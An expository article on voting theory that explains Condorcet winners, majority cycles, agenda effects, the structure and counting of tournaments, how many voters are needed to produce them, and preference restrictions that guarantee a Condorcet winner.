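# Condorcet winners, majority cycles and the solution concepts proposed to deal with them

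## What is a Condorcet winner, and how can majorities form a cycle?

A Condorcet winner is an option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher who studied such comparisons in the 1780s. He also found that there may be no Condorcet winner, because majorities can form a cycle: most voters prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. This is called the Condorcet paradox, or the paradox of voting. Theorists have since proposed many rules for choosing an option when it occurs, and they still disagree about which is best.

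Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never counts a vote against the option it supports, and lets any single voter break a tie by changing sides (Miller 2015, *Complexities of Majority Voting*). With three or more options, "what the majority wants" no longer has an obvious meaning, since there may be no option that is the favourite of more than half the voters. One natural response is to hold a majority vote between every pair of options.

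### Rankings, margins and the Condorcet winner

Voting theory usually describes each voter by a ranking, a list of the options from best to worst. An option can be anything the group might choose, such as a candidate, a budget or a version of a bill. A ranking covers all the options, so the voter can compare any two of them. It is also transitive, meaning that a voter who prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z. It does not show how strongly the voter prefers one option to another. The list of all voters' rankings is called a profile.

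A profile determines the result of every two-way vote. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If the margin is positive, x beats y; if it is zero, they tie. The majority relation is the record of these results for all pairs. It leaves out the size of each margin, so a 51 to 49 win and a 99 to 1 win look the same in it. When the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally, no pair can tie. The majority relation is then a tournament, like a competition in which every player meets every other player once and no game ends in a draw.

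One of Condorcet's own examples, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives in English, has sixty voters and three options. The votes imply that 23 voters rank the options a-c-b, 19 rank them b-c-a, 16 rank them c-b-a and 2 rank them c-a-b. Option a has the most first places, so it would win an election in which each voter names a single favourite. Yet a loses to b by 35 votes to 25 and to c by 37 to 23. Option c has the fewest first places, but it also beats b by 41 to 19, so it is the Condorcet winner.

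A Condorcet winner can also lose a real election. Foley and Maskin (2025) give the example of Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives. On the ballots cast, the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten either rival, Sarah Palin or Mary Peltola, head to head. But Peltola won under Alaska's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices.

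There can be at most one Condorcet winner, because if two options qualified, each would have to beat the other. A weaker requirement is that an option be undominated, meaning that no other option beats it, though some may tie with it. A group can have several undominated options, all tied with one another. Some works, such as *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026), call an undominated option a weak Condorcet winner and reserve "strong Condorcet winner" for an option that beats every other. In a tournament, where there are no ties, the two notions are the same.

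The case for choosing the Condorcet winner, x, is that if the group chooses another option, y, the voters who prefer x to y outnumber those who prefer y to x and can fairly ask why the smaller side got its way. If the group chooses x, nobody can make that complaint on behalf of any single rival. Foley and Maskin call this the majority will principle. They add that any rule that sometimes passes over a Condorcet winner thwarts a majority when it does so.

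A Condorcet winner can be the first choice of only a minority. In Condorcet's example, 18 of the 60 voters rank c first, 23 rank a first and 19 rank b first, but neither of the last two groups is large enough to outvote c on its own. Miller notes that with four or more options, a Condorcet winner may be nobody's first choice.

Some theorists think the case for choosing the Condorcet winner is incomplete. Eric Pacuit's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four options in which c is the Condorcet winner but beats b by only 11 votes to 10. Both b and c beat a by 13 to 8, but b beats d by 21 to 0, while c beats d by only 14 to 7. Over its three contests, b receives 44 votes in total, compared with 38 for c. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda would have chosen b on those totals. Theorists can therefore disagree about who should win even when there is no cycle. Some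 count contests won, while others think a one-vote defeat should not cancel much broader support elsewhere. Those who count contests won still have to deal with profiles in which no option wins every contest.

### The three-voter cycle

Majorities can form a cycle with as few as three voters and three options. For example, Ines ranks the options a-b-c, Jon ranks them b-c-a and Kay ranks them c-a-b.

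| Vote | For the winner | For the loser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | Ines, Kay | Jon | a beats b, 2 to 1 |
| b against c | Ines, Jon | Kay | b beats c, 2 to 1 |
| c against a | Jon, Kay | Ines | c beats a, 2 to 1 |

Each option wins one vote and loses one, so there is no Condorcet winner and no undominated option. If the group chooses a, Jon and Kay would both prefer c. If it switches to c, Ines and Jon would both prefer b. If it then switches to b, Ines and Kay would both prefer a. This is a cycle, a chain of majority wins that returns to its starting option.

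The economist Kenneth Arrow opened a famous argument with this profile in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), where he imagined a community choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. On Arrow's account, a rational individual ranks the possibilities once and then chooses the highest-ranked one available. If the community behaved this way, preferring a to b and b to c would commit it to preferring a to c. But two of its three members prefer c to a, so the majority relation is not transitive even though each member's ranking is.

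Each voter in the table has consistent preferences. Transitivity is a requirement on the preferences of one person, and the three majorities are different groups of people. Ines and Kay prefer a to b, Ines and Jon prefer b to c, and Jon and Kay prefer c to a. No voter with a transitive ranking could belong to all three majorities, because that voter would have to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The same reasoning applies to larger electorates, which is why Miller objects to the phrase "cyclical majority" in the singular. Ines, Jon and Kay each have a best option, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* observes, the group has none when it decides by pairwise majority.

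A profile does not need this perfect symmetry to produce a cycle. Condorcet's first example of a cycle, also available in English from the MAA, has the same first-place totals as the sixty-voter case above (23 for a, 19 for b and 18 for c) but different lower rankings. In this example, 23 voters rank the options a-b-c, 17 b-c-a, 2 b-a-c, 10 c-a-b and 8 c-b-a.

| Vote | Profile with a Condorcet winner | Profile with a cycle |
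|---|---|---|
| a against b | b wins, 35 to 25 | a wins, 33 to 27 |
| b against c | c wins, 41 to 19 | b wins, 42 to 18 |
| c against a | c wins, 37 to 23 | c wins, 35 to 25 |

An election in which people name only their favourite would give identical results for the two profiles. Nobody could tell from those results whether the group had a Condorcet winner, let alone which option it was. (The majorities in the cycle are not especially narrow, either. The largest is 70 per cent of the voters.)

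### Whoever sets the order

Committees and legislatures seldom vote on every pair of proposals. They usually put two against each other, drop the loser, put the survivor against the next proposal, and continue until one is left. If there is a Condorcet winner and everyone votes sincerely, backing the option they prefer in each vote, the Condorcet winner is chosen whatever the order, because it beats every proposal it faces.

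In the three-voter cycle, the order of the votes determines which option wins, even though every vote follows majority rule. Suppose a meets b first. Ines and Kay vote for a, which then loses to c because Jon and Kay prefer c. If b meets c first, b survives and then loses to a. If c meets a first, c survives and then loses to b. The option that enters last always wins, because it beats whichever option survives the first vote. Kay, whose favourite is c, can therefore get c chosen by arranging for it to come up last. Ines could do the same for a, and Jon for b.

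The losers would have trouble proving that the order of the votes decided the outcome, because the meeting holds only two of the three votes that make up the cycle. If c wins, the minutes record that a beat b and that c beat a, which looks like a clear victory for c. They don't show that b would have beaten c.

This result depends on sincere voting. If Ines sees that c, her last choice, will win the final vote, she does better to vote for b in the opening round, against her own favourite. Then b goes through with her vote and Jon's, and the same two voters give b a majority over c. When all three voters look ahead in this way, the last option to enter loses. Kay can therefore get c by opening with b against c and keeping a for the end. Jon, who likes a least and knows that b would lose to it, will join her in voting for c, which then beats a. The order still decides the outcome, but Kay needs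 a different order from the one that works when everyone votes sincerely.

Longer agendas are more complicated, even with sincere voters. The economist Duncan Black held that a motion's chances improve the later it comes up for a vote. Niemi and Gretlein (1985), in *A precise restatement and extension of Black's theorem on voting orders*, turned this into a theorem and derived advice for a chair. A chair who does not know which options majorities prefer should bring the options up in reverse order of the chair's own preference, with the favourite last. A chair who does know, and sees that there is no Condorcet winner, should pick the order that gives the best result, which may not put the favourite last.

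Miller finds the three-option pattern in the US Congress of the 1950s. Democrats proposed federal aid to the states for education, and Adam Clayton Powell, who represented Harlem, moved an amendment to deny the money to states with segregated schools. Northern Democrats preferred the amended bill, then the original bill, then no aid. Southern Democrats preferred the original bill, then no aid, then the amended bill. Republicans preferred no aid, then the amended bill, then the original. No bloc had a majority alone, and the rankings form the same cycle as those of Ines, Jon and Kay. Congress votes on amendments first and on the resulting bill last, so "no aid" is an option only in the final vote. Northern Democrats and Republicans passed the amendment, then Southern Democrats and Republicans voted down the amended bill. If the bill had included Powell's condition from the start, a motion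 to remove it would have failed, and then the bill would have failed too.

The account fits what happened, but the claim that most members preferred the original bill to no aid is inferred from what the blocs seemed to want, because this procedure allows no vote between those two options once the amendment has passed.

### What to choose when there is no winner

A group that does not want its chair to settle the matter needs a rule. A solution concept is a rule that assigns a nonempty set of chosen options to every majority relation, or to every profile. As *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) points out, this kind of definition assumes that a rule must handle whatever preferences the voters have, so the rule cannot leave out cycles.

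The rule chooses a set of options because a fair rule sometimes cannot choose just one. In the three-voter cycle, each option beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike therefore has no basis for choosing between them, and it must choose at least one. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein conclude in *Tournament Solutions* that every such rule must choose all three. A lottery, a casting vote or some other method then has to pick one of them. Condorcet's sixty-voter cycle is different because its majorities have margins of 6, 24 and 10, and his own remedy used such differences. In larger cycles, the options can also differ in which others they beat.

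A solution concept is Condorcet-consistent if it chooses only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Miller makes this part of the definition of a rule for tournaments, while Brandt and colleagues treat it as a property that a rule may or may not have. Two Condorcet-consistent rules agree on every profile with a Condorcet winner, so they can differ only when there is none. In that case, there may also be no best option in the usual sense of one that nothing else beats.

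## What shapes can majority cycles take?

A majority cycle can include every option or only a few that lose to all the others, so a group can have both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. The structure is easiest to see in a tournament, where no two options tie.

### Blocks in a line

Suppose Ines, Jon and Kay, the voters in the three-voter cycle, all rank a fourth option, d, first. The cycle among a, b and c remains, but d beats all three and is the Condorcet winner. If the voters all rank d last instead, a, b and c each beat d but still form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

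Every tournament has a layout of this kind. Two options belong to the same block if a chain of majority wins leads from each to the other. An option that isn't linked to any other in this way is a block on its own. If x in one block beats y in a different block, then every member of x's block beats every member of y's block. Otherwise, some member y′ of y's block would beat some member x′ of x's block. A chain of wins would then lead from x′ to x to y to y′ and back to x′, so all of them would belong to the same block.

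All the wins between two blocks therefore go the same way. The blocks cannot form a cycle either, since that would merge them into one. So they can be ordered with each block beating all the later ones, and every cycle lies inside a single block.

If the first block has only one member, that option beats everything else and is the Condorcet winner. If the first block has several members, each of them loses to another member, because a chain of wins inside the block leads to it. Options in later blocks lose to the whole first block. So a Condorcet winner exists exactly when the first block has one member. A cycle lower down does no harm to a group that only needs a winner, though it would still trouble a group that wanted a complete ranking. (Theorists call the first block the top cycle, and some propose choosing from it.)

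A block cannot have exactly two members, because each would have to beat the other. Four options can therefore divide into blocks in only four ways, and each way allows just one tournament, apart from renaming the options.

| Block sizes, first to last | Wins of the four options | Three-option cycles | Condorcet winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 3 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes |
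| 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | No |

### Counting three-option cycles

Any tournament that has a cycle has a cycle of three options. In a cycle of four or more, let x, y and z be three consecutive options, so that x beats y and y beats z. If z beats x, these three form a cycle. If x beats z, dropping y leaves a cycle with one fewer option. Repeating this step eventually produces a three-option cycle. Anyone checking a tournament for cycles therefore needs to look only at sets of three.

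The shortcut can fail when there are ties, as *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) points out for majority relations in general. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, while a ties with c and b ties with d. The four options form a cycle, but no three of them do.

In a tournament, the options' numbers of wins are enough to count the three-option cycles. There are C(m,3) = m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 ways to pick three options out of m. If the three do not form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. An option with s wins is in that position in C(s,2) = s(s − 1)/2 sets of three, one for each pair of options that it beats. Every other set of three is a cycle, so:

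number of three-option cycles = C(m,3) − the sum of C(s,2) over all the options

Here is the calculation for a tournament that is useful for comparing rules, the five-option example.

| Option | Beats | Wins (s) | C(s,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | 3 | 3 |
| b | c, d | 2 | 1 |
| c | d, e | 2 | 1 |
| d | a, e | 2 | 1 |
| e | b | 1 | 0 |

Five options form ten triples, and the last column adds up to six, which leaves four cycles. They are a-b-d, a-c-d, b-c-e and b-d-e, where each option beats the next and the last beats the first. A longer cycle, a-c-e-b-d, runs through all five options, so the whole tournament is one block and there is no Condorcet winner. Three voters are enough to produce this tournament. If Ines ranks the options a-b-c-d-e, Jon d-a-e-b-c and Kay c-e-b-d-a, all ten majorities are two votes to one.

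The formula also shows that a tournament has the most three-option cycles when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed in 1940 that the maximum is (m³ − m)/24 for an odd number of options and (m³ − 4m)/24 for an even number (recounted in Seedig 2015, *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*). The five-option example is close to its maximum of five. With many options, at most about a quarter of all sets of three can be cycles.

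Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a measure of consistency, which is 1 for a tournament with no cycles and 0 for one with the maximum number. The five-option example scores 0.2. The measure does not reliably indicate whether there is a Condorcet winner. Two of the four-option tournaments above have the same score because each has one three-option cycle, but only one of them has a Condorcet winner.

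The numbers of wins do determine the blocks. Any k of the m options have C(k,2) wins among themselves and at most k(m − k) against the rest. Their combined wins reach the sum of these two figures only if they all beat every other option, and then a block ends with them. With five options, the sums for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 7, 9 and 10. In the five-option example, the top one, two, three and four options have combined totals of 3, 5, 7 and 9 wins. Each total falls short, which confirms that the five options form a single block.

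### Groups of similar options

Some options within a single block may form a component, a group whose members all beat or all lose to any given option outside it. Several versions of a bill might form a component if they differ only in details that do not affect how they fare against other bills.

One majority cycle can be nested inside another. Brandt and colleagues give an example with five options, here called p, q, r, s and t. Options p, q and r form a cycle. Option s beats all three, all three beat t, and t beats s. If we treat p, q and r as a single option, it forms a second cycle with s and t.

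In this tournament s has three wins, p, q and r have two each, and t has one. The five-option example has the same totals. Since the numbers of wins determine the blocks and the count of three-option cycles, both tournaments consist of a single block and have four three-option cycles. But the numbers of wins don't determine the components, and the five-option example has none apart from the single options and the whole set.

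Components affect which option seems to deserve to win. Option s has the most wins, but all of them are against p, q and r. If these are three versions of one proposal, s has beaten the same proposal three times. Some theorists therefore want a rule to choose the best groups first and then the best options within them. Brandt and colleagues show that any such rule must choose all five options here, because a rule that treats all options alike cannot choose between the members of either cycle.

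Components can contain smaller components, and Seedig represents this nesting as a tree. Seedig found that tournaments rarely have any components when the winner of each pairwise comparison is chosen at random, but very often do when they come from more realistic simulations of voters.

### Every pattern can occur

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any pattern of majority wins and ties, there is a profile that produces it, even though each voter has a transitive ranking.

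The proof builds the profile two voters at a time. For each pair in which the pattern requires x to beat y, it adds one voter who ranks x first, y second and the remaining options in any order, and another who ranks those remaining options in the reverse order, then x, then y. Both voters prefer x to y. They disagree about every other pair, because one puts x and y above all the rest, the other puts them below, and they rank the rest in opposite orders. Together they therefore give x a margin of two over y and leave every other margin unchanged.

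Doing this for every pair that needs a winner, and adding no voters for pairs that should tie, gives a profile with the required pattern. In the five-option example, the two voters who make a beat b could have the rankings a-b-c-d-e and e-d-c-a-b. There are ten pairs, so the construction uses 20 voters. For m options, it uses at most m(m − 1). Every win has a margin of two, so one extra voter with any ranking makes the number of voters odd without reversing any win.

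A solution concept therefore has to deal with every possible tournament. McGarvey's theorem does not show that complicated tournaments are common, because their frequency depends on voters' actual rankings.

Some rules also use the sizes of the majorities. Holliday (2025) notes in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* that in 1987 Debord extended McGarvey's result to cover any set of margins. If voters cannot rank options equally, the margins must be all even or all odd. If w of n voters prefer x to y, the margin is w − (n − w) = 2w − n, which is even when n is even and odd when n is odd.

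McGarvey's pairs of voters are enough to prove Debord's result too. Even margins require one pair of voters for x and y for every two votes by which x must beat y. Odd margins also require a single voter, whose ranking gives every two alternatives a margin of 1 one way or the other. The difference between this margin and the required one is always even, so pairs of voters can make it up.

Debord's theorem lets us choose the margins, but not the number of voters as well. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three wins in a three-option cycle, so the winning votes in the three contests add up to at most twice the number of voters, and the average majority is at most two-thirds. In Condorcet's sixty-voter cycle, for instance, the winning sides have 110 of a possible 120 votes. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, use the same bound to show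 that no win in a three-option cycle can be unanimous. If one were, the other two winning sides would have at most one vote per voter between them, so they could not both be majorities.

### How many voters a pattern needs

McGarvey's construction uses far more voters than necessary. In the five-option example, it uses 20 voters when three are enough. A simple way to reduce the number is to use two voters for each option instead of two for each pair. One voter ranks x first, then the options that x should beat, then the rest. The other ranks the rest in reverse order, then x, then the options that x should beat, also in reverse order. Both voters rank x above the options it should beat, and their preferences cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for each of the m options takes at most 2m voters.

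*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) traces the later improvements. Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that m + 2 voters are always enough. Erdös and Moser's *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings* (1964) reduced the number to a constant multiple of m/log m, which grows more slowly than m.

A counting argument shows that nobody can do much better than that. Nineteen options form 171 pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are 2¹⁷¹ possible tournaments, or about 3 × 10⁵¹. Each voter has 19! possible rankings, so three voters have only about 3 × 10⁵⁰ possible profiles if it does not matter who holds which ranking. Each profile produces just one tournament, so three voters cannot produce them all. Stearns used an argument of this kind to show that, for large m, some patterns need more than 0.55 m/log m voters.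 The number of voters needed to produce every pattern is therefore of order m/log m.

### Committees of three and five

A committee of fixed size can produce every tournament only up to some number of options. A committee of two cannot produce any cycle, because one option beats another only if both members prefer it. A committee of three can produce every tournament on up to seven options, but not every tournament on eight.

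Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger (2013) established the result for seven options with a computer search that found three suitable rankings for every tournament. The failure at eight comes from work by Shepardson and Tovey (2009) on the share of voters behind each majority. In a committee of three, every majority is at least two-thirds. But in some tournaments on eight options, there are 20 results, out of 28, of which no ranking agrees with more than 13. The average support for those 20 results is therefore at most 13/20, or 65 per cent, whatever the electorate. At least one of them must fall short of two-thirds, so three voters cannot produce these tournaments.

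Three voters can produce all but 96 of the tournaments on eight options, but the share they cannot produce soon becomes large as options are added. According to Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, there are 903,753,248 tournaments on eleven options, counting two as the same if renaming the options turns one into the other. Three voters can produce 382,625,248 of them, or 42 per cent.

Suppose an electorate, however large, can produce a tournament in which at least two-thirds of the voters support each result. Shepardson and Tovey asked whether three voters can always produce the same tournament. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found that they cannot. The smallest counterexamples have ten options, and there are exactly 1,013 of them.

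The exact size of the smallest tournament that five voters cannot produce is unknown. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan first showed that it has between 12 and 38 options. The lower bound comes from a complete check of the tournaments on eleven options. For each one that three voters could not produce, a computer found five rankings that produce it.

The upper figure comes from a more refined version of the counting argument, which considers only tournaments in which the options' numbers of wins are as equal as possible. Once the rankings of four voters and each option's final number of wins are fixed, at most one tournament can result, whatever the fifth voter does. The fifth voter decides only the pairs on which the other four split two against two. The option that this voter ranks last loses all its undecided contests, so it must already have all the wins it needs. Any option that already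 has its full number of wins must lose its undecided contests. Once those contests are settled, the same reasoning applies to the remaining options, and repeating it determines every result.

For each assignment of wins, then, five voters can produce at most as many tournaments as there are profiles of four voters. On 38 options, they can produce fewer than 2^624.7 tournaments of the chosen kind, but more than 2^625.5 exist. Some of these tournaments are therefore impossible with five voters, although the argument gives no example of one.

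Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan also found an example with 43 options, called a Paley tournament. Number the options from 0 to 42, and let u beat v if v − u leaves the same remainder on division by 43 as some square number that is not a multiple of 43. Each option then beats exactly 21 others, and there are 903 pairs in all. For five voters to produce these results, at least three must agree with each one, which requires at least 2,709 agreements. No ranking agrees with more than 543 results, so five rankings can supply at most 2,715 agreements. The five voters can therefore fall short of that maximum by no more than six in total, so at least two of them must each agree with at least 542 results.

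The other half of the proof uses three-option cycles. Every ranking agrees with either one or two of the three wins in such a cycle. The five voters together must supply at least nine agreements, so at most one voter can agree with just one win. A computer search through the more than 1.6 billion rankings close enough to the best found no two that together satisfy this condition in every cycle, so five voters cannot produce the tournament.

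In their companion paper, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan narrowed the range to between 13 and 22 options. They began with the Paley tournament on 23 options. Bachmeier and colleagues had run a general-purpose solver on it for six weeks without getting an answer. The new method first lists every way five voters could rank five of the options and produce the tournament's majorities among them. There are 8,031 ways, but because of the tournament's symmetry only 2,591 need checking. The program then inserts the other options into the five rankings one at a time and backtracks whenever a majority comes out wrong. It ruled out every case in 22 hours on a laptop.

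Removing one option from this and similar tournaments led to the examples with 22 options. Eight of the resulting tournaments still cannot arise from the majority preferences of five voters, and reversing a single result in one of them gives a ninth. A separate program has checked a complete proof of this for two of the eight.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan raised the lower end of the range to 13 by also checking every tournament on twelve options, which they generated by adding one option in all 2,048 possible ways to each tournament on eleven. They found that five voters can produce any tournament on twelve or fewer options, even if every pairwise vote splits three to two.

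## Which voter preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner?

McGarvey's theorem shows that voters with transitive rankings can produce any pattern of majorities, so a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only if something limits their rankings. The best-known limit is that the options lie along a line, like the possible sizes of a budget, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of such voters always has a Condorcet winner. Theorists have since found many other conditions, most of which rule out all majority cycles.

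### Winners, cycles and rankings

On a finite set of options, every nonempty subset contains an undominated option exactly when the relation "beats" has no cycle.

If there is a cycle, the options in it form a subset in which each one loses to another. If there is no cycle, we can start from any option in any subset and repeatedly move to another member that beats the current one. This walk can never return to an earlier option, because that would complete a cycle. Since the subset is finite, the walk must end at an option that no other member beats.

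A Condorcet winner can exist even when other options form a cycle, as d did when Ines, Jon and Kay all ranked it first. But if d drops out, no winner is left. Ruling out cycles is therefore a stronger condition than having a winner, because it guarantees an undominated option whichever options remain. A still stronger condition is that the majority relation be a full ranking. A tournament without cycles always meets this condition, with the Condorcet winner ranked first, the winner among the rest second, and so on.

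When there are ties, a profile can meet one of the two demands without meeting the other. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give an example with four voters, two of whom rank the options a-b-c, one b-c-a and one c-a-b. Option a beats b and b beats c, both by three votes to one, but a ties with c. There is no cycle, and a is undominated, but the majority relation is not a ranking. If one of the first two voters is removed, the other three form the familiar cycle. Most of the conditions that theorists study avoid this problem because a profile that meets them still does after any voters or options are removed.

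### Options on a line

Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a single line so that every voter has a favourite and, on each side of it, prefers closer options to more distant ones. The condition does not restrict how a voter compares an option to the left of the favourite with one to the right.

Suppose a council of five must spend 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand euros on a playground.

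| Voter | Ranking of the amounts, best first |
|---|---|
| Ines | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Jon | 20, 30, 10, 40, 50 |
| Kay | 30, 40, 50, 20, 10 |
| Lena | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |
| Milo | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

The most common favourite is 50, but the median favourite, the third of the five in order of size, is 30. It beats 10 by four votes to one and each of the other amounts by three to two.

With any odd number of voters who have single-peaked preferences, the median favourite likewise beats every other option. Let x be the median favourite and y any option to its right. More than half the voters have their favourite at x or to its left. For each of them, x is either the favourite or lies between the favourite and y, so they all prefer x to y. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that x beats every option to its left.

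Preferences remain single-peaked when some options are removed, since the others keep their order on the line. Every subset of the options therefore has a Condorcet winner, and by the theorem above there can be no cycle. The council's majority relation is the ranking 30, 40, 50, 20, 10.

Choosing the median of voters' reported favourites also gives nobody a reason to lie. If Jon's favourite level of council spending is 20 and the median is 30, reporting 10 instead leaves the median unchanged. He can move it only by reporting more than 30, which raises it further above his favourite.

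### Voters on a line

It can be more natural to line up the voters than the options. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line so that, for every two options x and y, all those who prefer x stand at one end and all those who prefer y at the other. *Condorcet Domains* (Puppe and Slinko, 2025) describes a 1977 application in which Kevin Roberts considered voters whose preferred level of taxation depends only on their income, with poorer voters wanting higher taxes. Puppe and Slinko point out that there may be no such line if the state also subsidises families, because people with equal incomes may then disagree depending on how many children they have.

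With an odd number of voters, the majority's ranking is the same as that of the voter in the middle of the line. If the middle voter prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side of that voter, and together they are a majority. The council above is single-crossing with its members in the order listed. Ines and Jon prefer 20 to 40, for instance, and the other three prefer 40 to 20. Kay is in the middle, and the majority's ranking is the same as hers.

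Single-peaked preferences alone do not guarantee this. Suppose Jon's ranking changes to 20, 30, 40, 50, 10 and Kay's to 30, 20, 10, 40, 50. Both are still single-peaked and 30 still wins, but the majority ranking is now 30, 20, 40, 50, 10, which no member of the council holds. Conversely, voters with the rankings a-b-c, a-c-b and c-b-a are single-crossing in that order but not single-peaked, because each of the three options comes last for some voter, while single-peaked voters always rank one of the two ends of the line last.

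### Sen's condition

In 1966 Amartya Sen identified a condition that these cases share, called value restriction. It requires every set of three options to include one that no voter ranks best of the three, or one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks worst. Different sets of three can satisfy it in different ways.

Single-peaked preferences satisfy this condition because, of any three options on the line, the middle one is never ranked worst. With single-crossing preferences, some option in each three is either never best or never worst. In other cases, some option in each three is never ranked in the middle. For example, a council may be choosing between two sites for a library and two for a swimming pool, with each member ranking both library sites above both pool sites or the reverse. Any three sites then include one whose purpose differs from that of the other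 two, and every member ranks it above both or below both. Ken-ichi Inada studied such preferences in 1964 and called them group-separable. Under these preferences, every set of two or more options can be split into two parts so that each voter ranks the whole of one part above the whole of the other.

The three-voter cycle violates value restriction because each option is best for one voter, worst for another and in the middle for the third. For example, Ines ranks a first, Jon ranks it last and Kay ranks it second.

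Every three-option cycle requires this pattern. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. More than half the voters prefer a to b, and more than half prefer b to c, so at least one voter has both preferences and ranks the three a-b-c. In the same way, some voter ranks them b-c-a and some voter c-a-b. These are the rankings of Ines, Jon and Kay, which put each option first once, second once and third once. Value restriction therefore rules out three-option cycles, and a tournament with no three-option cycles has no cycles at all.

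With an even number of voters, value restriction rules out longer cycles with ties inside them. All margins are even, so every win is by at least two votes. If there were such a cycle, adding a copy of one of the voters would break the ties without reversing any win. The voters' preferences would still satisfy value restriction, but the result would be a tournament with a cycle, which is impossible.

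Value restriction is not necessary for a particular profile to avoid a cycle. Suppose three of five voters rank the options a-b-c and the other two rank them b-c-a and c-a-b. This profile violates value restriction, but the majority ranking is a-b-c.

If we know which rankings the voters might hold but not how many will hold each, value restriction becomes both necessary and sufficient to exclude cycles in every possible electorate. Three options have six possible rankings, which fall into two groups. One contains a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, and the other contains a-c-b, b-a-c and c-b-a. Within each group, every option takes every place once. If a set of rankings lacks at least one member of each group, then a missing ranking from one group and a missing ranking from the other put exactly one option in the same place. No other ranking puts that option there, so the set satisfies value restriction.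 Without a-b-c and a-c-b, for instance, a is never best. A set that violates value restriction must therefore contain a whole group, and three voters who each hold a different ranking from that group produce a cycle. Being single-peaked, single-crossing or group-separable is sufficient but not necessary.

A weaker condition is enough to guarantee a winner, though not to rule out cycles among the other options. Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that an odd number of voters always has a Condorcet winner if the options form a tree, a branching network without loops, and preferences are single-peaked along every path through it. In the simplest case, all the other options are attached to one hub, d, and every voter must rank d first or second. If more than half the voters share a favourite, that option wins. Otherwise d wins, because the only voters who prefer another option to d are those who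 rank that option first, and they are a minority. The other options can still form a cycle. If three voters rank the options a-d-b-c, b-d-c-a and c-d-a-b, d beats every other option, but a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If the network has a loop, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed.

### How many rankings can voters choose from?

A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings that cannot produce a majority cycle, however many voters hold each one. Sen showed that a set of rankings is a Condorcet domain exactly when it satisfies value restriction. Theorists have tried to find the largest Condorcet domains, partly because a larger domain seems to leave voters freer to disagree.

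All the single-peaked rankings for a given line form a Condorcet domain. To count them, fill in a ranking from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on. With m options there are m − 1 such choices, which gives 2^(m−1) rankings. For four options in the order a, b, c, d, these are:

abcd, bacd, bcad, cbad, bcda, cbda, cdba, dcba

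In 1978 a researcher named Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain could be larger. But in 1980 Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush found one with nine rankings of four options. John Craven, unaware of this history, proposed the same conjecture again in 1992, and Peter Fishburn refuted it with an example on five options. Fishburn then found a general recipe, the alternating scheme. It puts the options in a line and looks at the middle one of every three. If that option has an even position on the line, no voter may rank it best of the three, and if it has an odd position, no voter may rank it worst. On four options this gives:

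abcd, acbd, cabd, acdb, cadb, cdab, cdba, dcab, dcba

Fishburn's domains are the largest possible on four to seven options. On eight options, Charles Leedham-Green, Klas Markström and Søren Riis found by a computer search, published in 2024, that the maximum is 224, two more than Fishburn's. The maximum is unknown for nine or more options. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) gives the current records.

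| Options | Single-peaked | Fishburn's scheme | Largest known | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| 6 | 32 | 45 | 45 | 720 |
| 7 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 5,040 |
| 8 | 128 | 222 | 224 | 40,320 |
| 9 | 256 | 488 | 492 | 362,880 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,069 | 1,104 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

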